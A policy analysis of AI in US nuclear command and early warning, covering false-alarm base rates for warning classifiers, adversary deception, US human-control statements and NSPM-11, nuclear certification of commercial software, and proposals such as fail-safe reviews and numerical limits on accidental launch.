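Missile warning is a different task, and a narrow classifier suits it better than a language model. The classifier would sort each ambiguous event, such as an unexpected flash or radar track, into "attack" or "not attack". Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate classifier would produce more false alarms than correct ones. The following figures illustrate this problem but are not estimates for any real system.

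Suppose sensors record 1,000 ambiguous events a year, and the classifier wrongly labels 0.1 percent of the harmless ones as attacks. It will produce about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, and the classifier always detects a real attack, it will produce an average of one true alarm every 1,000 years, along with about 1,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real, even though the classifier correctly labels 99.9 percent of harmless events.

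| Situation | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Chance of attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, 1,000 events | 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Ordinary year, 1,000 events | 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary year, 1,000 events | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Week of severe crisis, 20 events | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3 |

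As the last row shows, officers should take the same alarm from the same classifier more seriously in a crisis, because an attack is much more likely. If they assumed that every alarm had a one in 1,000 chance of being real, they would then be too relaxed. Trusting the "99.9 percent" would make them far too alarmed in an ordinary year.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. A program that never reported an attack would be useless, yet in an ordinary year it would be correct about 999,999 times in a million. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce false alarms but, as Schelling noted, make missed attacks more likely.

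A second, fully independent sensor with the same error rate would reduce joint false alarms to one in a million (third row). If the two channels shared 1 percent of their errors, as in the earlier example of common-cause failure, the joint rate would be 11 in a million and only about one alarm in 12 would be real. Using the same AI model, or models trained on the same data, to interpret both channels could therefore make warning worse.

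Very low error rates are also hard to prove. As a rule of thumb, testers need about three million harmless events without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a million. At 1,000 events a year, that would take 3,000 years. Testing on simulated events would be quicker, but it would establish the classifier's error rate only for simulated events.

### Missing examples and deliberate deception

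Machine learning needs examples, and there is no data from a real nuclear missile attack. Payne points out that the record since 1945 includes only crises that ended without nuclear use, so it may make restraint look more reliable than it is.

The shortage is less serious for some parts of warning. Missile tests and space launches provide real infrared and radar data, from which software can learn to recognize a rocket and estimate its path. But these data don't show what hundreds of missiles launched together would look like after an enemy had jammed radars and destroyed satellites. Developers would have to simulate that attack, and the software would learn their assumptions about it. Strategic warning is harder still, because the software has to infer what a government intends from a few historical cases, none of which ended in a nuclear attack.

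An enemy can also try to mislead the classifier. It could make preparations for an attack look like an exercise, or repeat real exercises until the software and its users treat them as normal. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli analysts mistook the final preparations for another exercise. An enemy could stage signs of an attack to provoke an unnecessary alert. Error rates on randomly chosen test cases don't measure this risk, because an enemy will look for the cases in which the software fails.

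### The case for AI in warning

This arithmetic also supports a role for AI. If most alarms are false, a tool that finds innocent explanations could be very valuable. It could check an alarm against solar activity, announced rocket launches, equipment faults and data from other sensors faster than a crew could. Such a tool might have helped during the solar storm of 1967.

Suppose the tool correctly explained 90 percent of the false alarms in the ordinary year and wrongly explained 1 percent of real attacks as false alarms. Unexplained false alarms would fall from one a year to one a decade, and about one unexplained alarm in 100 would be real instead of one in 1,000. Those errors about real attacks are a serious problem if the tool can suppress a warning, and less serious if it only adds an explanation and the crew still sees the original data. But a crew that came to trust the explanations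 might stop checking them.

Many of these checks don't need machine learning, as NORAD's repairs after the false alarms of 1980 showed. AI would help most where the evidence is too varied for fixed rules, such as when radar tracks, weather and intelligence reports all bear on the same event.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes the best-known counterexample. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a satellite warning of a few American missiles to be false, partly because a real attack would almost certainly have been much larger. According to the article, probably no one can know whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion. Programmers could write Petrov's reasoning into software as a rule, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin with a small attack.

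AI could also give leaders more time to think. Roughly 8 to 23 minutes are available for warning and decision, so saving two minutes on processing would make a noticeable difference, especially at the lower end of that range. But leaders would benefit only if they used the extra time to deliberate, and not if commanders came to expect faster decisions or used the time to prepare a launch.

The potential gain is larger in strategic warning, where officials have more time to check an alert. A tool whose alerts were usually false could still be worthwhile if each one led only to another satellite photograph or a call to the other government, but not if an alert automatically sent bombers to other airfields, which could alarm the opponent.

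## Expert reviews: human control, certification and testing

Rules set in advance determine whether a mistaken alert leads to another satellite photograph or to bombers taking off. The United States has promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons and has a long-standing process for certifying nuclear equipment. These safeguards protect the president's decision and the path of a launch order better than the information the president relies on. They seldom cover commercial software that runs outside the formal boundary of NC3.

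### The wording of human control

The US government has described human control in several ways since 2022. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, collects most of the wordings. Two others come from the Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) and *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defense authorization act.

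| Statement | What humans must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, repeated by General Cotton of STRATCOM in 2025 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Declared policy |
| Biden-era framework, October 2024 | The same actions | Bound agencies until June 2026 |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
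| Section 1638, December 2024 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision | Law, without a penalty |
| US report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions, "in all cases" | Declared policy |

The word "informing" makes the largest difference, because it extends the posture review and the framework to the work that leads up to the president's order. Under the US-China statement, a machine could supply everything the president knew about an attack as long as a person gave the order.

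Section 1638 leaves out "informing" but adds two protections that the others lack. Under the section, AI should not compromise how weapons function or how crews confirm that a message comes from a real command authority. This wording could cover a commercial program that helps authenticate launch orders, but the section does not define "compromise", put any office in charge or require a test. It also supports using AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, agrees that it permits AI in early warning. Encode calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, although the framework came out two months earlier.

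The broader wording is hard to apply. In 2012 the Pentagon defined a weapon with a human in the loop as one that needs an operator to select and authorize each target. That definition suits a missile but not an intelligence summary, which has no target to authorize. An officer might count as a human in the loop just by reading the summary, or might first have to compare it with the original reports. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that governments have no shared definition of "human in the loop" or "human control". Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements for a similar reason, saying the term has no clear legal meaning.

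### What the June memorandum removed

Of the five texts, only the Biden-era framework gave agencies detailed instructions. It barred them from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human from nuclear decisions. An office that gradually came to depend on an AI tool, without meaning to remove anyone, might not have broken that rule.

Other parts of the framework were more relevant to commercial models in intelligence work. Agencies had to warn readers when they circulated an analysis based solely on AI output. For "high-impact" uses, they had to test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it where practicable, and train staff not to over-rely on it. They also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The list of high-impact examples did not mention missile warning, but the definition covered any AI whose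 output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant national security risks. Officials could waive the testing rules for a year at a time.

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded both the Biden directive behind the framework and "associated guidance", which almost certainly included the framework itself. The public text contains no nuclear clause. The administration may still support the principle, since it told the treaty conference a month before the memorandum that a human would stay in the loop. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which could contain a nuclear rule.

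The memorandum ordered replacements for some of what it removed. A new policy on AI in national security systems was due by September 3 and standard testing methods by October 3. The Pentagon also had until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. There is no public sign of the revised directive. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. Even a strict revision would have little effect on NC3, because the directive governs weapons that select and attack targets, not warning computers or language models that summarize reports.

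### Later defense acts

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 has many provisions on AI and many on nuclear weapons, but they hardly overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers missile numbers, new warheads and reporting duties, and does not mention AI. The AI provisions apply to the Pentagon as a whole. LawAI, a legal research group, highlights a framework for assessing AI models and new security requirements for buying AI systems. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists a ban on access to sensitive Pentagon cloud systems by people in certain countries, which would cover arrangements like Microsoft's use of engineers in China. Ordinary purchasing law therefore affects commercial suppliers more directly than any of the nuclear statements do.

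The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer nuclear rule for fiscal year 2027. Its June draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, so an AI system could still help choose the targets in the options that the president sees.

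The draft's general provisions on military AI may matter more for commercial components. They would require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and would set up a central file of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt. But the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, leaving fewer people to handle the added testing. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text of the act on December 8. The June provisions will have legal force only if the version the president signs includes them.

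### The decision and the information behind it

Read narrowly, these rules would allow a faulty model to write the assessment that persuades the president. The rules that cover "informing" would require a person somewhere in the process, but they do not specify what that person must be able to see or how much time they must have to check it.

Defenders of the present system can reply that existing safeguards deal with bad information, since sensor checks and trained crews have caught every known false alarm. They can add that the people who run nuclear forces are cautious about new technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where participants with government experience also noted this caution and said that much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI.

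This is a good reply for missiles already in flight, but a weaker one for signs of launch preparations, which a second sensor cannot explain, and for summaries that reach officers without the original reports. The workshop's participants also warned that people lose skills they stop practicing. A crew that relied on software for years might be less able to catch its errors than the crews who built the present record.

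### How nuclear certification works

Nuclear certification controls equipment more closely than any declaration does. The rules for NC3 components are secret, but the Air Force has published its general process for nuclear weapon systems, which is probably similar. It has six main steps:

1. The office responsible for a new item, or for a change to an old one, describes it and its possible effect on nuclear operations. Certification specialists decide whether it needs approval.
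2. The office and the specialists agree on a plan that lists the requirements, the tests and the officials who must sign.
3. Engineers test whether the item works with the weapon, aircraft or other equipment around it, and whether its design meets the safety rules. If software could affect arming or launch, a team independent of the developer also searches the code for errors and hidden functions.
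4. The responsible officials approve the item, and the Air Force adds it to a master list. Units may use only the versions on the list.
5. Inspectors examine the unit that will operate the equipment, including its procedures and the training and reliability of its people.
6. The approved design stays fixed. Anyone who wants to change it has to start again at the first step.

This process covers commercial products once the military installs them. A commercial chip or operating system inside a certified terminal becomes part of the design that engineers test and freeze. A cloud service that stores intelligence reports is normally outside that design, even if a nuclear planner reads the reports every day.

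The certification standards also have a limited purpose. The Pentagon requires measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, unauthorized arming or launch, unintended arming or launch, and loss of physical security. An authorized launch in response to a false warning would not violate any of these standards. Other rules govern the accuracy of warning systems, but certifying that a missile will launch only on a valid order does not show that the order was given for a sound reason.

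### One update, step by step

In a hypothetical case of commercial software entering this process, a terminal in a command post receives and displays warning messages. It runs a commercial operating system whose supplier issues a security update every month.

Engineers start from a frozen record of the approved software, which lists the exact version and digital fingerprint of every file. They work out which functions the update might affect. A supplier's security fix could delay a message, for example, if it changes how the computer manages memory. The engineers then install the update on a duplicate terminal in a laboratory. They send it normal messages, damaged messages and far more messages than usual. They also test how it handles a loss of power and whether it still works with neighboring equipment.

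An independent team can read the government's code line by line, but it usually has to judge the supplier's software by how it behaves, because the supplier may not share the code. Once officials approve a new version of the system, technicians install it at one site at a time and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

If this takes six months and each monthly update fixes two flaws, the terminal always has about twelve flaws that the supplier has already fixed for everyone else. Attackers can use the supplier's announcements to find them. Hurrying is also risky, because an update can contain a fault of its own, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

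The table compares three schedules under the following illustrative assumptions. One update in 200 contains a serious fault. Six months of testing catches 90 percent of these faults, and one month catches 70 percent. Each month, an intruder has a one in 1,000 chance of exploiting any given flaw on a connected terminal and a one in 100,000 chance on an isolated one.

| Schedule | Known flaws open | Serious faults installed per year | Faults plus intrusions per year, connected | Faults plus intrusions per year, isolated |
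|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install at once, untested | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Test for one month | 2 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| Test for six months | 12 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.007 |

The slowest update schedule is the safest for the isolated terminal but the worst for the connected one, where even untested updates would cause less trouble. The comparison treats a fault and an intrusion as equally harmful and ignores flaws that the supplier has not yet found. Still, it shows why a pace that suited the old isolated launch-message network could become dangerous if the military connected the same equipment to newer networks. Delaying updates would then carry more risk, though rushing them would be no safer than before.

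The rest of the Pentagon is trying to develop software faster. Guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If AI lets programmers produce changes more quickly, certifiers will have more changes to examine.

### Why models and clouds fit badly

An ordinary software update changes only some files, so engineers can concentrate on those. Retraining a language model may change almost all of its internal numbers. Engineers then have to repeat all the tests, because they cannot assume that the retraining altered only one function.

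Slow approval can also leave crews with an outdated model. If a developer releases a new model every three months and approval takes six months, two newer versions will be available when crews first use the approved one. The delay may not matter for a narrow task. For example, a program that recognizes missile plumes can remain useful for years if the missiles and sensors stay the same. The delay matters more for a general model if a later version fixes a weakness that attackers know about.

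A fixed copy of a model on the military's own computers can at least meet the sixth step of certification, but a hosted model that its developer keeps revising cannot. Cloud computing has a related problem, because even if the military certifies its own application, the cloud company continually repairs and replaces the shared machines and software underneath it.

One option would be to certify the boundary between a commercial cloud service and the nuclear command system, instead of the service itself. The certified system could accept information from the cloud through a one-way link, mark it as uncertified on the screen, and continue working if the link failed. This would prevent a faulty cloud from disabling the certified equipment, but a convincing but wrong report could still cross the link, so staff would still need an independent source to check it against.

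NSPM-11 adds to the pressure by directing agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It also requires rigorous testing and proposes a test range for national security AI, but it does not specify which requirement takes priority when a new model is ready before the tests are.

### What the expert groups concluded

The Federation of American Scientists based its conclusions on a one-day, unclassified workshop in February 2025. Thirty people attended from government, universities, research groups and philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the event. The report therefore records informed opinion, which the federation could not check against classified rules.

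The report's best-known finding, that the government had no guidance for managing the use of AI in NC3, was too strong at the time, because the Biden-era framework was still formally in force and the report itself quotes Section 1638. Elsewhere, the report states more carefully that attendees knew of no agreed process or measures for judging a proposed use. That claim is easier to defend, and NSPM-11 has made it more accurate by rescinding the general testing rules that might have filled the gap.

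Participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance, and more in using it for planning, targeting and advice to leaders. They thought rule-based software could combine warning data fairly safely, but worried about using generative models for the same task. They also pointed out that leaders could gain time to decide without AI. The report recommends comparing each AI proposal with simpler technology or a change of doctrine. For example, a president who did not plan to launch before the first warheads landed would gain more time than faster software could provide.

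*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a study in a national security journal, is more favorable to AI and argues that it could strengthen human control in some settings, such as guarding access to weapons. It describes lower-risk uses as those with small stakes, time for human review, clear measures of success, and a way to isolate the system if it fails. The Air Force's planned maintenance agent would meet most of these conditions. A system that judged missile warnings would involve high stakes and leave little time for review. The success of a model that summarized intelligence would be hard to measure, because nobody may ever learn what a foreign government intended.

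The study also counts commercial interest as a sign of lower risk. Civilian customers find many faults before the military would, but they don't test how a product behaves during a nuclear crisis. A popular product is also more likely to be used in several systems that are supposed to be independent.

The groups differ most over international agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes limits on nuclear AI as unlikely because inspectors could not verify them, even with very intrusive access. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) calls for governments to discuss how much human control they need and to set clear limits. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with shared terms and confidence-building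 measures.

Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different kinds of agreement. An inspector could not know whether a warning center changed its software after an inspection, so a ban would rest mostly on trust. An agreement to notify one another of false alarms needs much less verification. It could also reduce the risk, raised by the workshop's participants, that one government assumes the worst about another's automation.

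### Fail-safe reviews and numerical limits

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews. These are regular, independent examinations of how a nuclear force might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The group's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

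Williams's evidence that AI has entered nuclear work is mostly indirect. She cites its use in Ukraine and Iran, which shows how armed forces use it in conventional wars. Her proposal for a review does not depend on that evidence, because a review would be a good way to find out whether AI has entered nuclear work. Reviewers with high clearances could follow information from a commercial satellite or model to the president, through offices that each see only part of its path.

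A panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, examined US nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s, and the Navy later added coded locks to the missile-launching systems on its submarines. This suggests that an outside review can lead to a physical change. The precedent is less useful as a guide for AI, because a review every decade would miss most versions of a commercial model. A useful review would have to examine the current system and set conditions for later changes.

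*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a 2023 Institute for Security and Technology study cited by the Federation of American Scientists, examines how an opponent could exploit AI in nuclear command. Tests on ordinary data would not reveal this danger.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes instead that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch and require any system, with or without AI, to stay below it. Warhead designers have worked to numerical limits since 1968. The chance of an accidental explosion must be below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire.

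Engineers can support the warhead figures by analyzing switches and circuits whose failures they understand, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often a language model will mislead an officer during a crisis. Any estimate used to show that a system meets a limit of one in a million would therefore depend on assumptions that nobody could test directly. Such estimates could still help compare two designs, since an extra independent warning channel would lower the estimate under almost any assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* makes the related point that researchers have studied AI's effect on strategic stability more than the weaknesses of the AI systems themselves.

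### Matching safeguards to risks

The safeguards address different risks, and the oldest have the most evidence behind them.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Reach into commercial components | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control declarations | A machine orders a launch | Little, unless "informing" has a precise meaning | No known breach, but no outside verification |
| Section 1638 | AI weakens weapons or the checking of orders | Equipment inside NC3 | No public record of enforcement |
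| Nuclear certification | Faults, tampering, unauthorized launch | Installed products; few services or intelligence feeds | No known unauthorized launch; test results secret |
| Two kinds of sensor and trained crews | A false report of missiles in flight | Strong if the channels share no component | Caught every known false alarm; never faced a real attack |
| Warning labels on AI-only intelligence | Readers trust an unchecked analysis | Direct, including hosted models | Rescinded with the framework; no published results |
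| NSPM-11's supplier terms | A company disables or changes an AI system | AI only; satellite links and rockets excluded | Too new to judge |
| Realistic testing by outsiders | Software fails under attack or pressure | Direct if contracts allow access | Found serious flaws in other weapon systems |
| File of failures and near misses (proposed) | Offices repeat one another's errors | Direct if suppliers must report | None yet for military AI |
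| Fail-safe reviews (proposed for AI) | Dangers that cross office boundaries | Direct if reviewers may follow outside data | Coded submarine locks followed the 1990s review |
| Numerical limit on accidental launch (proposed) | Small risks add up across the system | Could include every component | Works for warheads; unproven for software and people |
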